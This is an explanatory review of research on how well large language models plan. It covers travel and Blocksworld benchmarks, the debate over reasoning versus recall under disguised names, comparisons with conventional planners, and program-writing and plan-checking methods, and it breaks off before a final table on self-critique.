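GPT-4 Turbo met all the constraints for 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests, and GPT-3.5-Turbo for none. When the researchers supplied the necessary information, so that the models only had to plan, the scores rose to 4.4% for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Every request had a solution, since graduate students wrote a valid plan for each one in about 12 minutes.

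These scores are low partly because a single mistake makes the whole plan fail. With the information supplied, GPT-4 Turbo passed 80.6% of the individual common-sense checks, but only 15.2% of its plans passed all eight. If the checks were independent, a pass rate of 80.6% on each would give about 18% on all eight, which is close to the observed 15.2%. The model nearly always chose a sensible route between cities. It did worst on constraints that involve several days. It kept to the budget in 25% to 37% of the plans, depending on difficulty, and met the hotels' minimum stays in 29% to 37%.

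When it had to find its own information, GPT-4 Turbo also searched too little. For seven-day trips, it saved an average of 0.8 flight searches in its notes, whereas the reference plans needed four. It then left out details or made them up.

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) tests planning without requiring the model to search for information. The prompt supplies all the flight connections, travel times and calendars, along with five solved examples. The benchmark has 1,600 problems about ordering the cities on a trip, 1,000 about meeting as many friends as possible in a day, and 1,000 about finding a time for a work meeting.

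In one trip problem, the traveller has 14 days and wants to spend seven in Reykjavik, four in London and five in Bucharest, meeting a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The only direct flights connect Reykjavik with London and London with Bucharest. The stays add up to 16 days, so they fit only if each travel day counts for both cities. The solution is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

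GPT-4 Turbo solved between 31% and 47% of the problems, depending on the task, and gpt-3.5-turbo between 7% and 20%. GPT-4 Turbo solved at least twice as many problems as gpt-3.5-turbo on every task, though this was a smaller ratio than GPT-4's over ChatGPT on Blocksworld. Its success was again limited to smaller problems. All five models in the study solved less than 5% of the trip-planning problems with ten cities. Asking the models to check and correct their own answers lowered their trip-planning scores.

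### Everyday planning since 2024

Natural Plan is no longer difficult for the best models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models without planning software as a baseline for its own system. The table compares these results with those from 2024, in percent.

| Task | gpt-3.5-turbo, January 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
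|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 7.3 | 31.1 | 5.3 | 98.4 |
| Meetings | 19.1 | 47.0 | 85.3 | 84.4 |
| Calendars | 19.9 | 41.2 | 82.9 | 93.0 |

GPT-5.4's 5.3% on trips probably reflects how it counts days more than how well it plans. La Malfa and colleagues inspected the answers and found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted a travel day only for the city of departure, whereas the answer key counts it for both cities. They consider the key ambiguous. A careful reader could work out the rule from the totals, as in the Reykjavik example, but a model that misses it will get nearly every trip wrong, even if it orders the cities well.

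The newer scores are also less exact than the old ones. They come from three runs of 50 problems per task, and another language model graded the answers. When La Malfa and colleagues repeated the grading of GPT-5.4's answers, its score on one task varied by 12 points. This variation is too small to affect the main result, since Gemini 3 Flash scored at least about twice as high as GPT-4 Turbo on all three tasks. Gemini 3 Flash also solved 97% of the obfuscated Blocksworld problems unaided.

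On TravelPlanner, the high scores come from models that had outside help. *TriFlow* (2025) reports that GPT-4o met all the constraints for 91.1% of the 180 validation requests when it worked inside a system that gathered the information, drafted a plan and revised it up to eight times.

Most models still do poorly on a harder travel benchmark. In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models search tools and 533 solvable requests. There were nine kinds of constraint, and a plan counted as a success only if it met every one that applied. In July 2026 the best model, GPT-5.6, succeeded on 46.2% of the requests. The median was 6.6%, and the worst model solved none.

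GPT-5.6 met travellers' unstated needs in only 46.3% of the cases where they applied, compared with at least 86.7% for every other kind of constraint. For example, a request might mention that a traveller is disabled, and the model must infer which facilities the hotel needs. The benchmark has a fixed list of facilities for each type of traveller, so some of these failures may be differences over what the traveller needs rather than bad planning. *Trip+* (2026), which tests travel planning over several turns of conversation, found a related weakness in agents, which often failed to follow the user's earlier requests.

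## Do language models plan by reasoning or by recalling familiar problems?

GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems when they used their usual names, but only 2% to 4% when Valmeekam and colleagues disguised the names. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 was matching patterns. One of them, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, used this result in a general argument about what language models can and cannot do.

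### The argument from renaming

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes what a language model does as "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model rebuilds text word by word from what it learned in training, so it can combine pieces of many documents into something new or get a familiar answer slightly wrong. It might write a valid plan because the problem resembles others in its training data, without working out what each action does.

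A correct answer can't show which of the two happened. Kambhampati compares the difficulty to the old interview question of why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who heard it had to think, but today a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has practised on lists of interview questions. Renaming is a way of asking a familiar question so that practice no longer helps. The argument has four steps:

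1. The rules, the starting state and the goal determine which plans are valid. The names make no difference.
2. The prompt gives all the rules, so a model that works from them has what it needs, whatever the names are.
3. Such a model should solve about as many renamed problems as ordinary ones, as conventional planning programs do.
4. GPT-4 solved far fewer, so it must have relied on the familiar names for most of its successes.

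A later experiment supports the last step. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati gave GPT-4 a key listing what each misleading word in the disguised problems stands for. Language models are good at translating between notations, so GPT-4 could in principle have turned the problems back into ordinary Blocksworld and solved them at its usual rate of about 34%. It solved only 10%, because it could not reliably combine translation and planning, though it could do each separately.

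Another result is weaker than it looks because it comes only from problems that text-davinci-002 had already solved. Valmeekam and colleagues gave the model those problems again with a different worked example in the prompt. Its accuracy dropped, although the new example changed neither the rules nor the solutions. But the model may have solved some of them by luck the first time, so almost any change to the prompt would have lowered the score.

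The argument shows that GPT-4 depended on names, but not that it recalled solutions. The names may instead have let it use general knowledge about blocks, such as that a block at the bottom of a tower is hard to pull out, which helps in choosing an action even in a new problem. "Approximate retrieval" is also a loose term. Kambhampati holds that when fine-tuning improves a model's plans, it has only turned planning into retrieval from memory, and on that view hardly any success would count as planning. The renaming test is valuable because it gives the theory a definite prediction that could turn out wrong.

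### People and unfamiliar names

People also find some versions of a problem much harder than others. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, call this the representational effect. In their simplest example, 73 × 27 is easier to work out than LXXIII × XXVII, though the numbers are the same.

The closest human parallel to disguised Blocksworld is a group of variations on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks of different sizes between pegs. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, describe versions in which monsters pass globes to one another or change the globes' sizes. The possible positions and moves correspond exactly to those of the original, yet in an earlier experiment the hardest version took people up to 16 times as long as the easiest. Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the difference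 to working memory, because someone who must imagine a globe at a new size and compare it with another monster's globe has little capacity left for planning ahead. People typically spent most of their time on moves that brought them no closer to the goal. Once they had mastered the rules, they finished quickly, whichever version they had.

Logic puzzles show a similar effect. In the Wason selection task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. You have to turn over D and 7 to test the rule, but most people choose D and 3. Many more people succeed when the rule is that drinkers must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave new puzzles of this kind to people and to several language models, including GPT-3.5.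 Both the people and the models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. Lampinen and colleagues also report an earlier finding that mathematics students and academic mathematicians scored below 50% on the arbitrary version. Content made little difference to people or models on very easy inferences, such as deciding which of two things is larger.

The third step of Kambhampati's argument is therefore too strong. Mathematicians can reason, and they still do worse when the content is arbitrary, so a drop after renaming does not show that a model cannot reason. The size of the drop is stronger evidence, because GPT-4 solved about 90% fewer problems after the renaming, whereas people given the monster puzzles took longer but still solved them.

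That comparison is uneven, though, because the people could make as many moves as they liked and learned at once when a move broke a rule, while GPT-4 had to write its whole plan without feedback. But GPT-4 had the rules in front of it throughout, so a shortage of working memory, the explanation given for people's difficulty, doesn't obviously explain GPT-4's. Valmeekam and colleagues tested people only on ordinary Blocksworld. Without a human score on the disguised version, nobody can say how much of GPT-4's drop was unusual.

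Bad grammar can't be the main cause of the drop, although the disguise made the English prompts hard to read by often putting a random string of letters and digits where a verb should be. PDDL doesn't use English grammar, yet with PDDL prompts and no worked example, GPT-4 went from solving 106 problems to solving three when misleading words replaced the usual names.

### Worked examples and taller towers

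If a model can reason from instructions, it should be able to learn a method from a demonstration. A chain-of-thought prompt demonstrates a method with worked examples that show every intermediate step. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* whether models learn the method or only copy the form of the examples.

The tests used an especially easy kind of Blocksworld problem, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. No block is ever in the way, so the planner only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order the goal gives. A tower of n blocks takes 2(n − 1) actions, one pick-up and one stacking for each block after the first. The worked examples had towers of two or three blocks, and the test problems had up to 20 blocks.

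The table shows the percentage of 261 such problems that each model solved, from the most general advice to the most specific.

| Advice in the prompt | What the advice applies to | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | anything | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Examples that give the state before and after each action | any PDDL problem | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
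| Examples that put every block on the table, then build the goal | all of Blocksworld | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Examples that build one tower from blocks on the table | only this kind of problem | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

GPT-4 scored 3.8% without advice, far below its usual Blocksworld score, because many of these towers are taller than PlanBench's limit of five blocks. The explanations in the examples helped considerably. When GPT-4 saw solved problems of exactly this kind without explanations, it reached only 8.8%.

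GPT-4 got little from advice that would apply to any planning problem, but it could use advice about a whole domain. The method for all of Blocksworld gave GPT-4 most of the gain it got from the narrow method, and it helped Claude 3 Opus more than the narrow method did. Stechly and colleagues conclude that only very specific advice worked well, but their figures do not quite support this.

The effect of the number of blocks is better evidence for their view. With every prompt, accuracy fell sharply as the towers grew taller than those in the examples. Adding the twentieth block takes the same two actions as adding the third, so a model that had learned the method should have been able to build the taller towers.

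A model that has learned the method perfectly can still make occasional errors. If it gets 2% of its actions wrong, it will complete the 38 actions for a 20-block tower without a mistake only 46% of the time. Stechly and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic, using long expressions that a solver simplifies one operation at a time. Only 118 different operations could occur, all with single-digit numbers and answers. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo each got all 118 right, yet GPT-4 Turbo failed more often as the expressions grew. The researchers concluded that occasional errors did not explain the failures. But a model that can work out 7 − 3 by itself may still pick the wrong number from the middle of a long expression, so the test does not rule out errors that occur only in long answers.

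In a coin-flip puzzle, GPT-4 Turbo had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a list of people had each flipped it or left it alone. It was right 56% of the time when it answered directly, little better than guessing. It scored 95.7% when simply asked to think step by step, 96.8% with incorrect worked examples, and 98.9% with correct ones. Writing out the steps helped a great deal, but the model could already do that, so the examples taught it almost nothing.

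### o1 and the disguised problems

OpenAI built its next kind of model around that observation. In September 2024 it released early versions of o1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The user does not see most of these steps.

Until then, newer models had improved on ordinary Blocksworld but not on the disguised kind. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems. GPT-4 still had the highest score on the misleading names, 4.3%, among the nine conventional models for which Valmeekam and colleagues had results.

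Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues tested o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini within a week of the models' release. Their fuller study, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), added the Logistics domain. The table gives the percentage of problems solved without a worked example.

| Problems | GPT-4 | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, ordinary names | 35.0 | 56.6 | 97.8 |
| Blocksworld, misleading words | 0.2 | 19.1 | 52.8 |
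| Blocksworld, random strings | 0.0 | 3.5 | 37.3 |
| Logistics, ordinary names | 7.5 | – | 94.0 |
| Logistics, random strings | – | – | 52.0 |

For the random strings, the researchers created a new disguise in case the published one was in the training data. They gave o1 these problems in PDDL, while GPT-4's score is for the older English version.

These results considerably weaken the recall explanation. A model that could only retrieve familiar solutions would not solve 224 of 600 problems written in newly invented strings. Kambhampati and his co-authors partly accepted this, describing o1 as an approximate reasoner and earlier models as approximate retrievers. But o1-preview's performance still depended heavily on names, and it solved fewer than half as many problems when random strings replaced them.

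o1-preview also failed on most of the longer problems. The researchers wrote 110 problems with six to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions take 20 to 40 steps. With ordinary names, the model solved 23.6% of them, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. Its hidden reasoning stopped getting longer on harder problems, so this early version may have had a limit on how much it could write before answering.

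The model was even worse at recognising when no plan exists. The researchers made 100 Blocksworld goals impossible by adding one more requirement to each. The model recognised 27 as impossible, gave an empty plan for 19, and wrote a full but invalid plan for the other 54. With random strings, it recognised only 16, and it declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

The improvement was expensive. Running a hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. On average, o1-preview took 40 seconds for an ordinary Blocksworld problem and 111 seconds for one with random strings. Fast Downward solved all 600 problems on a personal computer, taking a fraction of a second for each.

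### New problems in eight domains

By 2025, PlanBench's small problems were too easy to show what the best models could do. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote a much harder test for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they posted in November 2025 and have since revised to include newer models.

They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some plans need more than 1,000 steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench. Each model received the problem in PDDL, solved examples from two other domains and a short checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not run a planning program or other code. VAL checked the answers, and any valid plan counted, however long. For the disguised version,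 random strings replaced the names of all actions, objects and facts.

For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three conventional planners on the same problems, with 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory per problem. Two of them, Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, had each won a track of the 2023 competition, and the third, LAMA, is a common baseline.

| Solver | Ordinary names, out of 360 | Random strings, out of 360 |
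|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0125) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The study did not include the GPT-4 of 2023. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released two years later, solved only 20 problems, so the original GPT-4 would probably have solved few or none. GPT-3.5 solved none, which is consistent with ChatGPT's 6% on PlanBench's Blocksworld because the study's problems are much harder.

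Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the ordinary problems than any conventional planner. On the random-string versions, it solved 14 fewer problems, a drop of 5.7%, and finished three behind Scorpion Maidu. GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer and DeepSeek-R1 two-fifths fewer. The weakness that Kambhampati's argument relied on had almost disappeared in Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model.

The next table shows where the successes came from.

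| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5, ordinary / random | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 / 12 | 34 / 31 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 38 / 33 | 44 / 40 |
| Floortile: robots paint a pattern | 21 | 10 / 3 | 25 / 18 |
| Miconic: run an elevator | 45 | 35 / 28 | 36 / 35 |
| Rovers: collect samples and images on a planet | 31 | 14 / 10 | 16 / 15 |
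| Sokoban: push boxes to marked squares | 22 | 15 / 7 | 15 / 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners, tighten nuts | 30 | 45 / 38 | 45 / 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 27 / 21 | 30 / 34 |

Gemini's overall lead on the ordinary problems depends on including Childsnack and Spanner, two domains where plans repeat the same few actions many times. On the other six domains together, Gemini solved 156 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 181. Small differences may be due to chance, since each model had a single attempt. For example, Gemini solved four more Transport problems with random strings than with ordinary names, though the random strings are unlikely to have made the problems easier.

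### Recognising a problem in disguise

Disguising a domain hides its names but keeps its structure. Google's models show some of their reasoning, and Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the original domain, for example by inferring that a grid in which an agent pushes things had to be Sokoban. It regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

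A model that recognises a disguised domain such as Sokoban can still use what it learned about it in training, which is a subtler form of recall. But if Gemini's high score on the disguised problems depended on recognition, it should have lost much more in the four domains it did not recognise. It lost seven problems in each group, going from 141 solved to 134 in the unrecognised domains and from 104 to 97 in the four it recognised.

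Gemini also wrote much more before answering when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Similarly, people took longer to solve the monster puzzles than the disks and pegs. Random names made the problems harder, but Gemini could still solve most of them.

In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. Stechly and colleagues had demonstrated this method to GPT-4, but GPT-4's accuracy still fell as the towers grew. Gemini used it without being given a Blocksworld example and solved 34 of 45 problems in a set that went up to hundreds of blocks. The newer models can also apply a method over many steps. GPT-5 wrote a valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step would get a plan of that length right only about 18% of the time.

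The model may well have learned a method like this from textbooks, but it still has to apply it correctly to new blocks and arrangements. That differs from both remembering a solution and searching through possible plans. Few people would say that students who use long division are just recalling answers, and the model is doing much the same thing.

These models need far more computing power than conventional planners. A conventional planner runs on one processor core and typically solves a problem within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of memory on specialised chips to run. Someone who already has a problem written in PDDL would usually do better to use a planner.

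### Which states can be reached?

A valid plan needs only one route to the goal, but some planning questions require knowing about all the routes. For instance, recognising that a goal is impossible means establishing that no sequence of actions leads to it, and o1-preview did badly at this.

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the difference in 11 openly available models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters. They used ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark of 1,040 questions from 13 planning domains. The models answered directly, after step-by-step reasoning, or while keeping notes in files. The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly after step-by-step reasoning, for six of the eight question types.

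| Question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Does this plan reach the goal? | 93.1 |
| What is the state after this action? | 76.2 |
| What can ever become true from here? | 56.9 |
| What must become true in every plan? | 53.8 |
| Which actions are possible now? | 39.2 |
| Which actions can ever become possible? | 6.9 |

The researchers then asked whether one general planning ability could explain the pattern of right and wrong answers across all the models. A version with two abilities fitted better, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. It gives the chance that model i answers question j correctly as

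p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each. Because the formula multiplies the chances of getting each part right, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on the first part and a 10% chance on the second has a 9% chance of answering correctly.

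The first ability mainly concerns single actions and their effects, and the second concerns what can be reached through any sequence of actions. In the Qwen3.5 models, greater size and step-by-step reasoning both clearly improved the first ability. Size had an estimated effect of 4.34 on the first and 0.07 on the second, and step-by-step reasoning slightly lowered the second. Qwen3.5-27B could use a complete list of what could be reached much better than it could produce one, and its score on the third question in the table rose from 56.9% to 70.0% when the researchers supplied the list.

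Huang and colleagues tested none of the leading commercial models, so the same limit may not apply to them. Corrêa and colleagues' results don't show whether it does, because they counted only valid plans and never asked a model to recognise an impossible goal. Their Sokoban scores are consistent with models still being weak at this. A Sokoban player has to recognise hopeless positions, because a box pushed into a corner can never come out, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of those problems while Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

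### How much of the argument still holds

Kambhampati's argument was largely right about GPT-4. It could not reliably plan from rules in its prompt once the familiar names were replaced, and neither a key to the new names nor step-by-step prompting brought it close to its score with the original names. The experiments with people show only that these failures don't prove GPT-4 could not reason at all.

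The argument has failed as a claim about language models in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 new problems in which every name was a random string, many of them in domains it did not recognise. GPT-4.1's score of zero on the disguised problems is consistent with a narrower claim about models without special training in reasoning. But Kambhampati wrote in 2024 that nothing in the training or use of language models suggested they could do principled reasoning. Reasoning models are still language models that write one token after another, although developers train them differently and let them write more before answering.

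His point about guarantees still holds. A conventional planner such as Fast Downward returns only valid plans, and given enough time and memory it will find a plan if one exists. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models guarantee neither. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 ordinary problems, and a user would have needed a validator to tell which.

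## Did planning improve when the model wrote a program or had its plans checked?

GPT-4 was better at programming than at planning. When it planned unaided, it had to write out every action, and a single wrong step made the plan fail. Some researchers therefore had it write a program that produces the plans. Others gave its plans to software that could check or repair them.

### One program for a whole domain

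Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 for a Python program that could solve any problem in a given domain. Planning researchers call this generalised planning. The conversation had four stages:

1. **Summary.** GPT-4 received the domain and two example problems in PDDL and described the domain in words.
2. **Strategy.** It proposed a simple method that did not involve searching through possible plans.
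3. **Program.** It wrote the method as a function that takes a problem's objects, initial state and goal, and returns a plan.
4. **Debugging.** Software ran the function on up to ten training problems. If the function crashed, took more than 30 seconds, or returned a badly formed or invalid plan, GPT-4 received the error message and corrected the program. It had up to four of these rounds.

In the Delivery domain, a robot carries newspapers from a home base to the safe locations that need one. One of GPT-4's programs adds four actions to the plan for each of these locations: pick up a paper at the base, move to the location, deliver the paper and move back. A plan for 40 deliveries therefore has 160 actions. A language model that writes all 160 itself can get any of them wrong, but the program repeats the same correct pattern.

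The plans are longer than necessary. The robot has no reason to return after its last delivery, and the pick-up rule lets it carry several papers at once. The program also never checks where the robot starts. Its first action would be illegal if the robot started anywhere but the base, but the test problems did not reveal this flaw.

Silver and colleagues repeated the conversation ten times for each of seven domains and tried each program on 30 new problems, most of them much larger than the training problems. In Delivery, the training problems had 9 to 17 objects and the test problems had 70 to 100. The table gives the average percentage of test problems solved. The last column is for PG3, an earlier method that searches for a list of if-then rules that solves the training problems, without using a language model.

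| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-4, no debugging | GPT-4, names removed | GPT-3.5 | PG3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery: take newspapers to customers | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Forest: hike across a grid | 100 | 62 | 11 | 32 | 100 |
| Gripper: carry balls between rooms | 90 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Ferry: ship cars between islands | 80 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Heavy: stack items, heaviest first | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
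| Spanner: collect spanners, tighten nuts | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Miconic: run elevators in several buildings | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 62 | 24 | 4 | 5 | 86 |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were much further apart here than on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 received the same error messages as GPT-4, but its programs had many different faults and did not seem to improve.

A conversation usually ended with a program that solved either every test problem or none, so GPT-4's 90% on Delivery means that roughly nine of its ten programs worked. In every domain except Miconic, at least one of the ten conversations produced a perfect program. A program's performance on the training problems nearly always showed whether it was good. Someone who tried up to ten conversations per domain could therefore have solved six of the seven domains completely, as many as PG3 did.

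PG3 failed only on Heavy, because its rules can compare two items but can't express "the heaviest item overall". GPT-4 wrote ordinary Python, so it could sort the items by weight. Heavy is also the best evidence that GPT-4 was not recalling a published solution. Silver and colleagues invented the domain for the study, so neither it nor a program for it could have been in the training data.

GPT-4 still depended on meaningful names. When the researchers replaced every name with a label such as "predicate1", its average score fell from 62% to 4%, much as its Blocksworld score had collapsed under obfuscation. One of the ten Delivery programs and one of the ten Gripper programs still solved every task.

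GPT-4's failures on Spanner and Miconic both came from missing facts that are only implicit in the example problems. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way corridor and must pick up enough spanners on the way to the nuts at the end. The domain's rules don't specify that the corridor is one-way. The only clue is that the example problems list links in one direction, and GPT-4 usually assumed that the worker could walk back. In Miconic, the only sign that there are several buildings is that some pairs of floors have no above-or-below relation.

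The approach works only where a simple method exists. In those domains the finished programs are very fast, beating the conventional planner LAMA by a wide margin. Listing every action that a problem's objects make possible often slows LAMA down, whereas the programs go straight from the problem to a plan. Many domains, including Sokoban, have no such method. GPT-4 correctly identified this for Sokoban, where it is well known, but not for the logic puzzle Slitherlink.

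### Voyager and Minecraft

A program can also be one step in a longer plan that changes as the work goes on. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, built a system of this kind for Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. Better tools need better materials, so a player usually makes wooden tools first, then stone, iron and diamond ones. GPT-4 controlled the character by writing short JavaScript programs. Voyager has three main parts:

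- **Curriculum.** GPT-4 receives a description of the character's possessions, surroundings and past successes and failures, and proposes a next task that should be new but not too hard.
- **Skill library.** Voyager saves every program that worked. When a new task comes up, it finds the five most relevant saved programs and adds them to the prompt, so that GPT-4 can build on them.
- **Feedback loop.** Voyager runs the new program and returns any error messages, along with messages from the game, such as that the character needs two more planks. A separate GPT-4 prompt judges whether the task is complete. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.

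Voyager obtained 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agent designs that Wang and colleagues adapted for comparison. They ran the main tool-making tests three times for each design. Voyager made iron tools in all three runs, after 21 rounds on average, and a diamond tool in one. AutoGPT, the best of the other designs, also made iron tools in all three runs but needed 135 rounds and never made a diamond tool.

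Wang and colleagues report that Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did, which implies about 11 items for GPT-3.5. They call this a "quantum leap" in coding ability, but the ratio overstates the difference in skill because successes in Minecraft build on one another. Suppose an item requires five skills in a row. A model that masters each skill 90% of the time will get the item 59% of the time, while one that masters each skill 60% of the time will get it only 8% of the time, so being 1.5 times as good at each step makes a model more than seven times as likely to get the item.

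The prompts may also have favoured GPT-4. Wang and colleagues designed Voyager around GPT-4 and replaced only the model that wrote the code, so GPT-3.5 had to follow instructions written for GPT-4. Different instructions, smaller tasks or more worked examples might have helped it. The same objection applies to Silver and colleagues' prompts. But better prompts would probably not have removed the gap, since GPT-4 also solved nearly three times as many LeetCode problems as GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's tests. GPT-4's advantage in Voyager is therefore credible, but the figure of 5.7 comes from only one system.

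Much of Voyager's success came from the system built around GPT-4. When random tasks replaced the curriculum, the number of items it discovered in Minecraft fell by 93%. The number fell by 73% without the prompt that judged whether a task was complete.

The game also helped, because impossible actions fail in Minecraft and Voyager can usually try again. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) points out that a simulator such as Minecraft acts as a checker, although researchers often fail to acknowledge it. GPT-4 sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which does not exist in Minecraft, or burning cobblestone as fuel, which the game does not allow. Either mistake would have made a written plan fail, but Voyager lost only a few rounds to it.

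### Repairing GPT-4's plans

Kambhampati's group had already tested how much outside help improves plans in Blocksworld and Logistics. Valmeekam and colleagues first gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a conventional planner that starts from any sequence of actions and changes it until no flaws remain. For comparison, they also started LPG from an empty plan and from a random plan as long as GPT-4's. The table shows the average number of search steps LPG needed.

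| Domain | Empty plan | Random plan | GPT-4's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 15.8 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Logistics | 77.5 | 144.4 | 51.3 |
| Blocksworld, misleading words | 15.8 | 20.5 | 16.1 |

Every repaired plan was valid, as LPG guarantees. Starting from GPT-4's plans let LPG finish in somewhat fewer steps with the ordinary names, but not with the misleading ones. About a third of GPT-4's ordinary Blocksworld plans were already valid and presumably needed no repair. If so, LPG took about 13.5 steps on average to repair the others, only slightly fewer than when it started from nothing. The final plans were also longer when LPG started from GPT-4's drafts, at 10.8 actions compared with 8.5.

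In a second experiment, GPT-4 repaired its own plans. The validator VAL checked each plan, a program turned VAL's error report into a new prompt, and GPT-4 tried again, up to 15 times. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this on 50 problems from each domain, all of which GPT-4 had already failed. The last column of the next table shows GPT-4's estimated score on all the problems, assuming that those 50 were typical of its failures.

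| Domain | Solved unaided | Failures corrected with VAL | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34% | 41 of 50 | 88% |
| Logistics | 14% | 35 of 50 | 74% |
| Blocksworld, misleading words | 4% | 5 of 50 | 14% |

The successful corrections took between three and four rounds on average with ordinary names and seven with misleading ones. VAL's reports were just as accurate for the disguised problems, but GPT-4 could rarely use them.

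Valmeekam and colleagues asked 49 people to solve a Blocksworld problem alone and another 48 to solve one with a plan from GPT-4 to consider. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or mental effort. Three people in the second group accepted an incorrect suggestion, and two of them submitted it as their answer.

### Can a model check its own plans?

VAL works only if someone has written the rules in PDDL, so a model that could check plans would be convenient. Checking a plan also seems easier than finding one. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested GPT-4 as the checker on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 wrote a plan and was then asked, in a second prompt, whether the plan was valid and what was wrong with it. The process stopped when GPT-4 approved a plan or after 15 rounds.

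GPT-4 solved 40 problems with a single attempt, 55 when it checked its own plans and 88 when VAL checked them. The last score matches the 88% estimate from the earlier experiment. Of the 92 plans GPT-4 approved, 38 (about 41%) were invalid.

Valmeekam and colleagues also report that GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 invalid final plans, or 84%. This exaggerates how often it missed errors, because the process ended as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan. Most final plans were therefore ones it had approved, and the count leaves out those it had rejected earlier. GPT-4 wrote about 350 plans and rejected more than 250 of them. If most of those were invalid, it caught most of the bad plans it saw. It still approved many bad plans because it wrote several for most problems and could miss an error in any of them.

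Self-checking worked much better in a 2025 Google DeepMind study, *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues). The researchers told Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, exactly how to check a plan. For each action, it had to look up the preconditions, decide whether they held and write out the resulting state, which is the procedure VAL follows. The model had 16 solved examples to help it plan and up to ten rounds of correction. For the first two rows of the table, it also checked every plan five times and took a majority vote. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

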